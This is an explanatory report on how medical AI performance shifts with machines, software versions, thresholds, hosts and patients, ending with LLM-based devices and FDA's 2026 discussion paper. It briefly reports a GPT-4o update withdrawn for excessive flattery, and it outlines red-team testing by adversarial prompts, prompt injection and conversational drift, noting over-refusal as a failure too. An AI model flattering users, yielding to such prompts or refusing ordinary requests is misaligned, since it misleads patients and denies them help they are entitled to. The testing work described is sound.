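Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on past images of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The system's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, was 6.3% (95% confidence interval 6.1% to 6.4%) for the 77,840 women imaged on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia. The rate was 10.9% (10.0% to 11.8%) for the 4,692 women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions.

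Kelly and colleagues describe this as a doubling, though the ratio is closer to 1.7. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but differences between the women might explain some of it, because each woman had her mammogram on only one machine. Overall results were similar for Hologic, GE and Siemens equipment. An authorization that specified only the manufacturer would therefore not have accounted for the one clear difference, between two models from the same company.

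The team then ran the system at 12 London sites for about two months from late 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They set the first thresholds using historical data, mostly from 2016, and reset them after about two weeks.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Human first reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
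| Human first reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the historical and the London data, as in the calculation above. Monitoring only AUC would not have revealed that the system was flagging two to three times as many women as the first reader did.

The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 only just met that target. At service 2, the AI's rate remained more than 5 points above the first reader's, so two weeks of data were not enough to settle the threshold there. Besides the new machines, the human readers had become more selective since 2016, and the mix of cases had changed.

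In the Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial program, iCAD's ProFound AI, to 22,673 mammograms from a single screening program that used three types of machine. They first chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity for all the machines together, then did the same for each type separately.

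| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Median score (0 to 100) | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Cancers flagged at 23 | 67 of 74 | 23 of 35 | 19 of 21 | 109 of 130 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 | |
| Flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
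| Cancers flagged at own threshold | 65 of 74 | 27 of 35 | 19 of 21 | 111 of 130 |

Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third and caught two more cancers overall. Some of that improvement may not hold on new data, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, and the GE threshold is based on only 21 cancers. Part of the reduction in flagged mammograms also came from a stricter threshold for Siemens, which missed two cancers that the common threshold had caught.

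The evidence for the difference in scores is stronger. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors, the average score on the Philips machine was still about 10 points lower than on the other two. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Even with a separate threshold for Philips images, the program missed 8 of the 35 cancers on them. Radiologists missed only 2, but the comparison favors them, since most of the cancers are in the data because radiologists found them. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may be unsuitable for the program. However, the evidence for a worse ranking on the Philips machine is weaker than it looks, because the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 86.8% for GE and 87.7% for Siemens, with wide and overlapping confidence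 intervals.

iCAD had licensed the program for all three machines, and neither the screening program nor its radiologists knew beforehand that the scores differed. A list of permitted machines would not have protected anyone here. The authorization also has to fix a threshold for each machine, or say how the user should set one.

### When the software changes and the threshold stays

A software update can have the same effect on performance as a new machine. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a tuberculosis detector on the same chest X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive sputum test.

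| | Old version, threshold 0.217 | New version, threshold 0.217 | New version, threshold 0.480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |
| People sent for a sputum test | 1,568 | 2,138 | 1,633 |
| Tuberculosis cases found | 253 | 270 | 253 |

The new version was slightly better at ranking, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.76. But a clinic that installed it and kept the old threshold would have needed 570 more sputum tests to find 17 more cases, or about 34 tests per additional case. The old version needed about 6 tests per case. A clinic with spare laboratory capacity might accept this trade, but it should do so deliberately.

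Both versions read the same images, so neither the patients nor the X-ray equipment can explain the difference. However, the specificity figures will not apply to ordinary screening, because of the operational-profile problem described earlier. Nearly everyone in the collection had a sputum test because a radiologist had already seen something abnormal, and people with clear X-rays would have been easier to classify.

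The effect of an update is hard to guess from the version number. The 2022 paper *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* reports the threshold at which two products reached 90% sensitivity. For CAD4TB, it dropped from 62 to 50 between versions 6 and 7, so a clinic that stayed at 62 would have missed more cases. For qXR, it barely moved, from 61 to 60. A drafter should therefore specify the software version and the threshold together, and require the threshold to be rechecked whenever the version changes.

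The imaging machine also has its own software, and updates to it are easier to overlook. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied a type of ultrasound that measures the stiffness of a breast lump from the speed of a wave passing through it. They trained several models on data from the original software, then tested them on 385 patients whose lumps a physician had measured with both the original and the updated software. The first speed measurement averaged 2.95 meters per second with the original software and 4.80 with the update.

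Two of the models became better at ranking lumps, with AUC rising from 0.902 to 0.941 for one and from 0.872 to 0.934 for the other. The AUC of a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847, though the drop was only just statistically significant. Resetting the third model's threshold would not repair it, because the threshold does not affect the ranking. All the ultrasound machines came from one manufacturer, so an authorization that specified the equipment but not its software version could have covered both sets of measurements.

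### Pathology scanners

The scanner's effect is easier to isolate in pathology than in mammography, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several machines. Thiringer and colleagues tested foundation models this way in 2026. According to *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026), the models' AUC remained largely stable across scanners, but their predicted probabilities shifted. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes the same result and adds that larger models were not reliably more robust.

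Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, had 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six machines and used five foundation models to predict whether each tumor had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of treatment. On the 224 test specimens, the raw output for the same tissue varied between scanners by 32% to 45% of its average size, depending on the model, so the variation must have come from scanning. The percentages exaggerate the practical effect when the average is close to zero, and the results do not include how often a patient's predicted mutation status changed.

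Gao and colleagues trained models to distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes in breast cancer images. They trained on images from two scanners and tested on images from a third, with each scanner taking a turn as the test scanner. They measured F1, which combines the share of dividing cells that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. On the unfamiliar scanner, a large foundation model scored 0.814, and a small network trained to imitate it scored 0.725.

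Adding one constant to all of the small network's scores raised its F1 to 0.762, which matched the best possible threshold, even one chosen using the correct answers from the new scanner. This recalibration closed about two-fifths of the gap, and five unlabeled images from the new scanner were enough to get within 0.005 of the full improvement. Closing the rest of the gap required changes inside the network. Each scanner had processed different patients' slides, so some of the difficulty may not have come from the scanner.

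A larger benchmark, PathoROB, compares medical centers instead of individual scanners. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 centers. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists the differences between centers that it captures, which include staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocols. For each image, PathoROB finds the images that the model represents as most similar and counts two kinds of neighbor:

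- images of the same tissue class from another center (SO)
- images of another tissue class from the same center (OS)

The robustness index is SO / (SO + OS). An index of 1 means that the model never treated different tissues as similar because they came from the same center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. It also reports that performance still dropped between centers after researchers standardized the stain colors and corrected the models' representations.

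The index shows that a model can detect where a slide came from, and earlier work found this effect to be strong. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), cancer classification used representations from ten models, and the errors came from confusion with other kinds of tissue from the same center. The index is not an error rate, though, and a model with a score of 0.8 might still support an accurate product.

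Further training can make these models less sensitive to scanner differences. *Contrastive fine-tuning* describes training them on matched images of the same tissue from different scanners and stains. This raised the index of all seven models in the experiment, in one case from 0.470 to 0.836. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, but results also improved in a separate test on scanner and stain combinations left out of training. Carloni and colleagues' own training method reduced the variation between scanners by 69% for one model but only 8% for another.

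If such training becomes standard, long lists of named scanners will be harder to justify. A maker would still have to show that its finished product is robust, because the benchmark doesn't include the threshold that a product uses.

### Retinal studies that found stable accuracy

Several studies of retinal cameras reached the opposite conclusion from the mammography studies. Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), whose affiliations include Acer Medical, evaluated Acer's VeriSee DR program in *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The program's developers had fine-tuned it on images from a Canon camera. Tsai and colleagues tested it on 1,407 images from three other camera series and found no significant difference in accuracy.

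*Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Aduriz-Lorenzo, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of another program, DRISTi, on images from four groups of cameras. It describes DRISTi's performance as "robust and consistent across all evaluated camera types." Most of the team works for Artelus, the company that makes DRISTi.

Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, used a much larger set of 19,408 images from Thailand's national screening program. They concluded that the algorithm did better than human graders on every camera.

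| Study | Camera groups | Sensitivity, lowest to highest | Images without referable disease that the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | 3 | 89.4% to 95.7% | 5.8% to 10.7% |
| Aduriz-Lorenzo and colleagues | 4 | 93.2% to 100% | 0% to 13.8% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 8 | 89.7% to 98.7% | 1.8% to 6.7% |

Sensitivity was about 90% or higher on every camera in all three studies, which is good evidence that these programs do not fail badly when the camera changes. It is weaker evidence against a smaller but still important drop in sensitivity. Judging from Tsai and colleagues' confidence intervals, only about 47 of the images from one camera, the Topcon NW400, showed referable disease. VeriSee DR caught 42 of them, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity on that camera runs from 80.6% to 98.2%.

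The criterion for a suitable camera was a measured sensitivity above 87% and a specificity above 85%. With 47 diseased images, a camera on which the true sensitivity was only 85% would have a 43% chance of passing the sensitivity requirement. Even a test against a fixed benchmark of 95% would detect a drop in sensitivity to 90% only about a third of the time. The comparison with the original Canon camera was less certain than such a test because the Canon figures came from an earlier study of other patients.

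The study by Aduriz-Lorenzo and colleagues has the same weakness, with between about 34 and 47 diseased images per camera group. For mammography, Kelly and colleagues estimate that a subgroup needs 150 to 200 cancers to give a confidence interval for sensitivity of plus or minus 5 percentage points. No camera group in either study had close to 150 diseased images. A company needs fewer if it photographs the same eyes with both cameras, as Eyenuk did for EyeArt.

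The false alarm rates are more informative. VeriSee DR flagged 5.8% of the images without referable disease from the Topcon NW400 and 10.7% of those from the Kowa cameras, about the same ratio as between the two Hologic machines in the UK. DRISTi flagged about 13% of such images from the Canon cameras and 14% from the Topcon, but 1.3% from the Zeiss and none from the CrystalVue. The confidence intervals for the Canon and Topcon do not overlap with those for the Zeiss and CrystalVue, so the results are not consistent across cameras.

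The cameras may not have caused these differences. Each camera photographed different patients, and more than half of DRISTi's false alarms were images with mild disease, which is easily confused with the moderate disease that the program is meant to detect. If the Canon and Topcon groups contained more mild cases, they would have produced more false alarms with any camera. VeriSee DR's specificity for detecting any retinopathy, including mild disease, also differed between cameras. It was 73.9% with one Topcon series and 56.9% with the Kowa cameras, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that the program might have mistaken small camera artifacts for early signs of disease.

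These studies may have missed an effect of cameras on sensitivity, because they include several times more healthy images than diseased ones, which makes a difference in false alarms easier to detect. A regulator told there is "no significant difference" should ask how many diseased cases were tested on each device and how large a loss of sensitivity the data can rule out.

### What naming a sensor leaves open

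The two company studies also removed unreadable photographs before measuring accuracy, and cameras can differ most in readability. In the Thai data, 21% of the images were unreadable, with the share ranging from 6% to 43% depending on the camera. The algorithm could be equally accurate on the readable images from two cameras but leave many more patients without a result when used with one of them.

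Two of the eight camera groups share the model name Kowa Nonmyd 7 but have different resolutions. About 15% of the images were ungradable at 10 megapixels and 28% at 16 megapixels, yet a scope statement that specified only "Kowa Nonmyd 7" would cover both groups. The patients also differed between cameras, and Srinivasan and colleagues mention room setup and lighting among the possible reasons for the varying results.

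In 2020, researchers reported on a field test of a Google retinal model that had performed extremely well on two collections of stored images. According to Cai and colleagues, its performance declined when clinicians used it in 11 rural Thai clinics. They suggest older imaging software as one explanation but offer no evidence that it was the cause. The model was the same, so the difference must lie in something about the clinics, such as the patients, staff, rooms or equipment.

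In the newer field study of IDx-DR in Karlsburg, some nurses failed to get an image far more often than others, which suggests that performance also depends on the operator. Specifying the camera does not reduce that difference. IDx-DR's US authorization does come with a training program, but training cannot guarantee that every operator will be equally skilled.

In pathology, performance may depend more on the stain than on the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning* reports a test in which seven models had to find the matching piece of tissue among 256 candidates. Before the additional training, they succeeded 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56% to 83% when only the stain differed. This comparison slightly overstates the stain's effect, because the images with different stains came from neighboring slices of tissue, not the same slice. All 13 stains were versions of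 hematoxylin and eosin, the standard stain in pathology. Paige Prostate's authorization specifies an exact scanner but requires only the standard stain, so it may leave the larger source of variation less controlled.

Patients are the hardest part of a context to hold constant. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews tuberculosis detectors and shows how much performance can vary even when the product, version and threshold are fixed. In a South African study, the detector qXR had a specificity of 87.3% among people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% among people who had, because old scars look like active disease.

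Putting those two figures into the operational-profile formula gives an overall specificity of about 82% if 10% of the healthy people at a clinic have had tuberculosis before. If 35% have, which is roughly the share in Codlin and colleagues' Vietnamese collection, specificity falls to about 70%. A change like this in who visits the clinic would therefore raise the share of healthy people sent for unnecessary tests from about 18% to 30%, even with the same equipment and settings.

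The rates of missed cases and false positives also depend on the patients. Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the sensitivity of two products was 13.4 percentage points lower among people with HIV, whose tuberculosis is often less visible on an X-ray. Among hospital patients in Lima, qXR's sensitivity remained about 91%, but its specificity was only 32% to 44%, probably because many of the patients had other lung problems.

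Performance can carry over between places when the conditions are similar enough. In a study of people with symptoms in five countries, CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity and 70.3% specificity. The researchers used the same eligibility rules and testing in every country and chose the threshold from the study's own data. The result is encouraging for authorizing a product across several countries, but the study's context was much narrower than "for use with digital chest X-rays."

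### Predictable and poor

Fixing the context reduces the number of things that can change, but it doesn't improve the results and sometimes preserves bad ones. At the common threshold, the Swiss program flagged only 5% of mammograms from the Philips machine and missed a third of the cancers. A screening program that kept everything constant could have expected similarly poor performance every year.

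Freezing the software has a similar drawback. At about 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB version 6 had a specificity of 61.4% and version 7 had 72.8%. A program that stayed with version 6 to keep its results stable would have sent about 114 more people for unnecessary tests out of every 1,000 without tuberculosis. Updating the Lunit detector mainly helped people who had already had tuberculosis, the group for whom these products tend to work worst. For them, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.73.

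An authorization therefore needs a minimum standard of performance as well as a named context. The IDx-DR trial, for example, had minimums for both sensitivity and specificity. The standard should apply to each named device separately, because an average over several devices can hide poor performance on one of them. In the Swiss data, overall sensitivity at the common threshold was 84%, but sensitivity on the Philips machine was 66%.

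It also needs a way to allow improvements. PathAI's acceptance tests for new scanners and monitors do this for a viewer. A similar test for a detector would run the old and new versions side by side on recent local cases, reset the threshold, and switch only if the new version meets the standard. Chen and colleagues recommend much the same procedure, plus a plan for returning to the old version. They acknowledge that not every clinic can afford this, and suggest that a poorer program might start by recording software versions and tracking how many people it refers for tests.

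## Fixing the context of a product built on a language model

The maker of an imaging detector can fix most of its context by naming the machine, the software version and the operating threshold. A product built on a language model has more parts, and the company that sells it often controls only some of them. Another company may train the model and run it on its own servers, and may change the model or the servers at short notice.

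### What an authorization has to fix

| Element | What to record | What can change if the authorization leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights version | The exact dated version of the trained model | The supplier replaces the model, and the test results describe one that nobody is using |
| Numerical precision | The number format in which the host stores the weights and does its arithmetic | A host compresses the weights to save money, which can add errors |
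| Chips and serving software | The type of chip, the serving program and its version, and the settings for choosing each word | The same weights give different answers, or badly formed ones |
| System instructions | The full text that the maker places before every conversation | One edited line alters what the product asks, refuses or recommends |
| Tools | Each program that the model can call, and what that program may do | A model that could only draft an order can now send it |
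| Data sources | The documents and records that the model can search, with their dates | Answers follow an outdated guideline |
| User group | Who uses the product, and with what training | An answer meant for a doctor reaches a patient who cannot check it |
| Step at which output takes effect | What happens to the output next, and who or what checks it first | A draft becomes a decision |

A model's brand name does not identify its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. A product tied to a dated version would have avoided the change, but suppliers also retire old versions, so the product's maker has to plan for a replacement on the supplier's schedule.

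The last two rows of the table concern people and procedures, so no software setting fully controls them, but they still affect risk. The law firm WSGR notes that the same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. The authorization therefore has to specify the user even if every technical element stays the same.

### How much the host matters

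A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the host calculates a score for every candidate, then either picks the one with the highest score or draws at random from the likely ones. A host that always picks the highest score should always give the same answer to the same question, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, which makes the scores depend on the order of the additions, and that order can vary.

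Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips, or different numbers of chips, add in different orders. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that choice.

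*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measured how hardware and batch size affect models that reason at length before answering. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, and the tests varied only the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (the number of requests the host processes together). With a common 16-bit number format, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating in 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation but took more memory and time.

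The 9% figure is close to a worst case. One of the mathematics tests, AIME, has only 30 problems a year, so three changed answers move the score by 10 percentage points. Small differences also have far more chances to grow in a long chain of reasoning than in a product that extracts one number from a sentence.

The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a maker cannot hold it constant by specifying a chip. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a large open model 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the service ran more slowly. Most of the original 80 answers probably differed only in wording, which matters less to a patient than a different recommendation would.

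Faults in the host can do more damage than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three that overlapped during August and early September of that year:

- The routing system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
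- A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high scores to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- A code change exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for the same chips, which sometimes made the host drop the most likely token.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of requests misrouted was much smaller, because each person sends many messages. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so the people affected could get a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not catch the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

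The same weights can behave even more differently when separate companies run them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, lets other vendors serve them. In September 2025 it sent 2,000 requests to its own service and to each of several vendors, and counted how often the model called a tool. The model made 522 calls on Moonshot's own service and 513 on a faster version of that service, which gives some idea of the ordinary variation. Most vendors were in a similar range, but three had only 217, 134 and 94 calls. At another vendor, where the total was in the normal range, 46 of 553 calls did not match the format the tool required.

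Serving software explains at least some differences of this kind. In October 2025, a contributor to vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, investigated why vLLM did badly on Moonshot's test. One cause was that it omitted a marker that opens the model's turn. Fixing this and two other faults raised the number of valid tool calls from 218 to 971 with the same weights. A product that depends on tools could therefore stop working properly after a move to another vendor, even if its weights still matched the version in its authorization.

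A maker that runs its own servers can record and freeze the chips, precision and serving software. A maker that rents the model usually cannot, so it needs an acceptance test that it repeats for every host and at regular intervals. In 2024 the consultancy Innolitics proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Such a test would catch a fault like the missing marker, but not necessarily one like Anthropic's routing error. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a nightly set of 300 would include an average of 2.4 misrouted requests, with a 9% chance of including none. Some misrouted requests might also still get a good answer. At 16%, the set would include about 48.

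### UpDoc: conversation outside, fixed rules inside

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. FDA (2025) published the clearance letter and the company's summary of the product.

A trained clinician first sets up the patient's plan in a web portal. The plan includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about low readings, high readings and symptoms. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. A glucose meter can also send readings directly. The software then computes the next dose from the clinician's rules.

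That calculation can raise or lower the dose by no more than 20% at a time, unless the clinician sets another limit. Increases can occur only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Decreases can occur daily, but repeated ones trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

FDA's decision summary calls the part that talks to patients a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. The company describes the service as using one, and Innolitics accepts that description. The omission may explain why the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found that FDA did not appear to have authorized any device enabled by generative AI, and why MedTech Dive later reported that no marketed device used the technology in a regulated way. It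 is debatable whether a product whose model only collects data is a "GenAI-enabled device" in FDA's sense.

The public record fixes some of the eight elements much more firmly than others.

| Element | UpDoc's public record |
|---|---|
| Weights version, precision, chips and serving software | Not named |
| System instructions | Not published |
| Tools and data sources | The clinician's plan, the patient's reports, connected glucose meters |
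| User group | Adults with type 2 diabetes who have a prescription, and trained clinicians; not people with type 1 diabetes |
| Step at which output takes effect | Before the dose calculation, as data for the clinician's rules |

FDA may have seen more technical detail in the confidential application. Its summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", so no published trial shows how patients fared. The evidence consists of software tests, cybersecurity tests, and a usability study in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. FDA found that they could do so without errors that would compromise safety, but the summary doesn't include the number of participants or how often the app recorded a spoken reading correctly.

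### What a misheard number could do

Suppose a patient takes 20 units of long-acting insulin, and the clinician's rule raises the dose when the average of seven morning readings is above 130 mg/dL. This rule is invented, but UpDoc's change plan refers to averages of several readings. The true average is 120. If the app mistakes a spoken 118 for 180 once, the average rises to about 129 and the dose stays the same. If it makes the same mistake twice in a week, the average rises to about 138 and the dose goes up unnecessarily.

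The default limit would then hold the new dose to 24 units. Persistent errors could still add up, because three increases of 20% would take the dose from 20 units to almost 35. The clinician's maximum or a report of low blood sugar symptoms might stop this earlier.

The limits protect less against omissions. If the patient mentions feeling "a bit funny" after lunch and the model records no symptom, nothing triggers the lock. The dose calculation would be correct for the data it received. How often this happens depends on the model, its instructions and how patients talk, so a maker can measure it only on the deployed configuration.

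### What UpDoc may change

FDA also authorized a PCCP for UpDoc. FDA's summary announces six categories of change but lists five, and the company's summary also has five:

- default settings and clinical definitions, such as which words count as symptoms of low blood sugar
- insulin products and their dose ranges
- additional dosing features
- the user interface, including new languages such as Spanish and Mandarin
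- other ways of entering data

Each new version must pass every automated test. Readings imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and the insulin dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same data and settings always produce the same dose.

A deterministic rule gives the same dose every time for the same inputs, but the rule itself can still be bad. The company describes the additional dosing features as staying within the "cleared dosing logic", yet FDA's list includes sliding scales, which set an insulin dose directly from the latest reading. A sliding scale would not average out a misheard number as the weekly rule did in the example, so an error in conversation would affect the patient more directly, even though the condition on dosing logic would still be met. The maker should therefore repeat its tests of spoken entry before adding such a feature,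 even if the conversation software has not changed.

None of the five categories clearly covers replacing the language model, so the company would have to judge under the ordinary rule whether a replacement needs a new application. The plan includes new languages, but they raise a similar issue, because a model that records symptoms reliably in English may not do so in Mandarin. Translating the buttons changes the interface, but accepting reports in a new language also changes the data that reach the dosing rules.

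### FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI-enabled medical devices. The paper is not guidance, and according to its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it neither proposes policy nor sets expectations for evidence in applications. FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

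The FDA would assess the risk of each software function on two axes. The first is what the function does and how independently it acts. At the lowest level, it gives information that does not direct the user, such as a heart-risk score. At higher levels, it gives information that directs the user, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts autonomously. The second axis is the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

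Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), which quotes FDA's paper at length, gives the agency's examples of lower and higher risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin is high risk, even though the product only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

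A function can also change position during use. A conversation that begins with general information may drift into telling the patient what to do, so FDA would judge realistic conversations rather than single answers. For a product like UpDoc, an assessor would have to follow a misheard reading through to the dose it affects, because collecting data looks harmless if the assessor considers only the conversation.

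FDA would test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", rather than the foundation model alone. IDx-DR's trial similarly tested the camera, operator and software together. A supplier's score on a public medical benchmark would not be enough on its own.

FDA proposes ten groups of non-clinical tests, from which each maker would select according to the product's use and risk. They cover safety, clinical skill, reliability across conditions and patients, and the use of tools. FDA says the way physicians are trained and evaluated inspired the approach "at a high level". One reliability test repeats and rephrases the same request, which could reveal the kind of host effects Yuan and colleagues measured.

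The test closest to context binding is S.2, on scope maintenance and boundary adherence. According to Innolitics, testers would try to move the product outside its authorized role by several means:

- adversarial prompts, written to defeat its restrictions
- prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model reads
- emotional pressure
- long conversations that drift gradually out of scope

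The product also fails if it refuses too much. Otherwise a maker could pass by building a product that declines almost every request.

For an insulin app limited to type 2 diabetes, a tester might have a patient mention halfway through a conversation that a specialist has changed the diagnosis to type 1. Another patient might insist that a doctor has approved a double dose before a wedding. The tester would then check that the app still helps an eligible patient who asks an ordinary question about a missed dose.

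S.2 can thus show whether a limit in the labeling holds when a user pushes against it. If a product stays in scope in all 300 independent test conversations, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, but only for conversations like those in the test. A user trying to get around the limit will look for cases the testers missed.

### Clinical confirmation and later monitoring

FDA suggests five ways to confirm the results of these tests with patients or in realistic settings:

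1. The maker runs the product on real inputs from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the product runs during care but staff cannot see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the product's answers in real cases.
5. A prospective study follows patients, in some cases with random assignment.

FDA would not require a prospective study for every product. A shadow deployment can reveal a lot at little risk, as Google's mammography trial in London showed. When a question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the product with a clinician panel's consensus or with a median clinician. It asks for advice on sample sizes, which are hard to set without an agreed measure of success.

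FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterward. The maker might repeat the original tests on a schedule and after any change to the model, and track changes in the patients or the data. Independent clinicians might review samples of real conversations.

How well reviewing a sample of conversations works depends on how common the errors are. If clinicians review 200 conversations a month and 1% of conversations contain a serious error, the chance that a month's sample contains none is 13%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 82%. Sampling would usually find the more common error within a month or two, but the rarer one could go unnoticed for several months. For errors that could kill a patient, monitoring is a weak substitute for limiting the dose or testing before release.

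### When the model's supplier makes the change

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) normally assumes that the device maker starts a change and tests it before release. With a rented model, the supplier may make the change, and the device maker may find out only afterward. In a paper for an advisory committee, FDA acknowledged that foundation models may not themselves be medical devices but "are intended to change rapidly over time."

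The 2026 discussion paper asks how makers should detect and respond to these changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A contract might require the supplier to keep a dated version available and give notice before replacing it. Notice would give the maker time to test the new version, but it would not cover a fault that the supplier has not found. Anthropic's routing error, for example, was not a planned update. Tests that check for a substituted model can help detect undisclosed changes.

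FDA also proposes a voluntary, confidential master file that the supplier of a foundation model would submit directly to FDA. The file could describe the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards, and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents.

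Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The file could spare FDA repeated reviews of the same background, but it would describe only what the supplier chose to disclose, and FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A hospital or device maker that buys many copies of a model could push for an update commitment in its contract, while a small company might have to accept the supplier's terms.

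### Comments on the paper

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported more than 500 comments, which gave widely varying advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supported the two axes but wanted objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, it argued, two makers could describe similar products differently, and a small difference in description could bring a much larger regulatory burden. It also opposed treating every patient-facing product as riskier, because information to discuss at a later appointment differs from advice to change a medicine now. The Chamber is right about this difference, but the authorization would then have to specify that the patient discusses the information at an appointment before acting on it.

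The Chamber preferred tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". This is the stronger position for context binding because a maker can show that its product records symptoms correctly in a particular group of patients, whereas a good general score does not show which tasks the product does badly.

Provider groups were more concerned about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. The American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk. Holding the makers responsible is reasonable for the weights, instructions and serving software, which a hospital usually cannot inspect. It is less convincing where the hospital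 connects its own records or lets untrained staff use the product. An authorization that records who controls each element would make it easier to divide responsibility.

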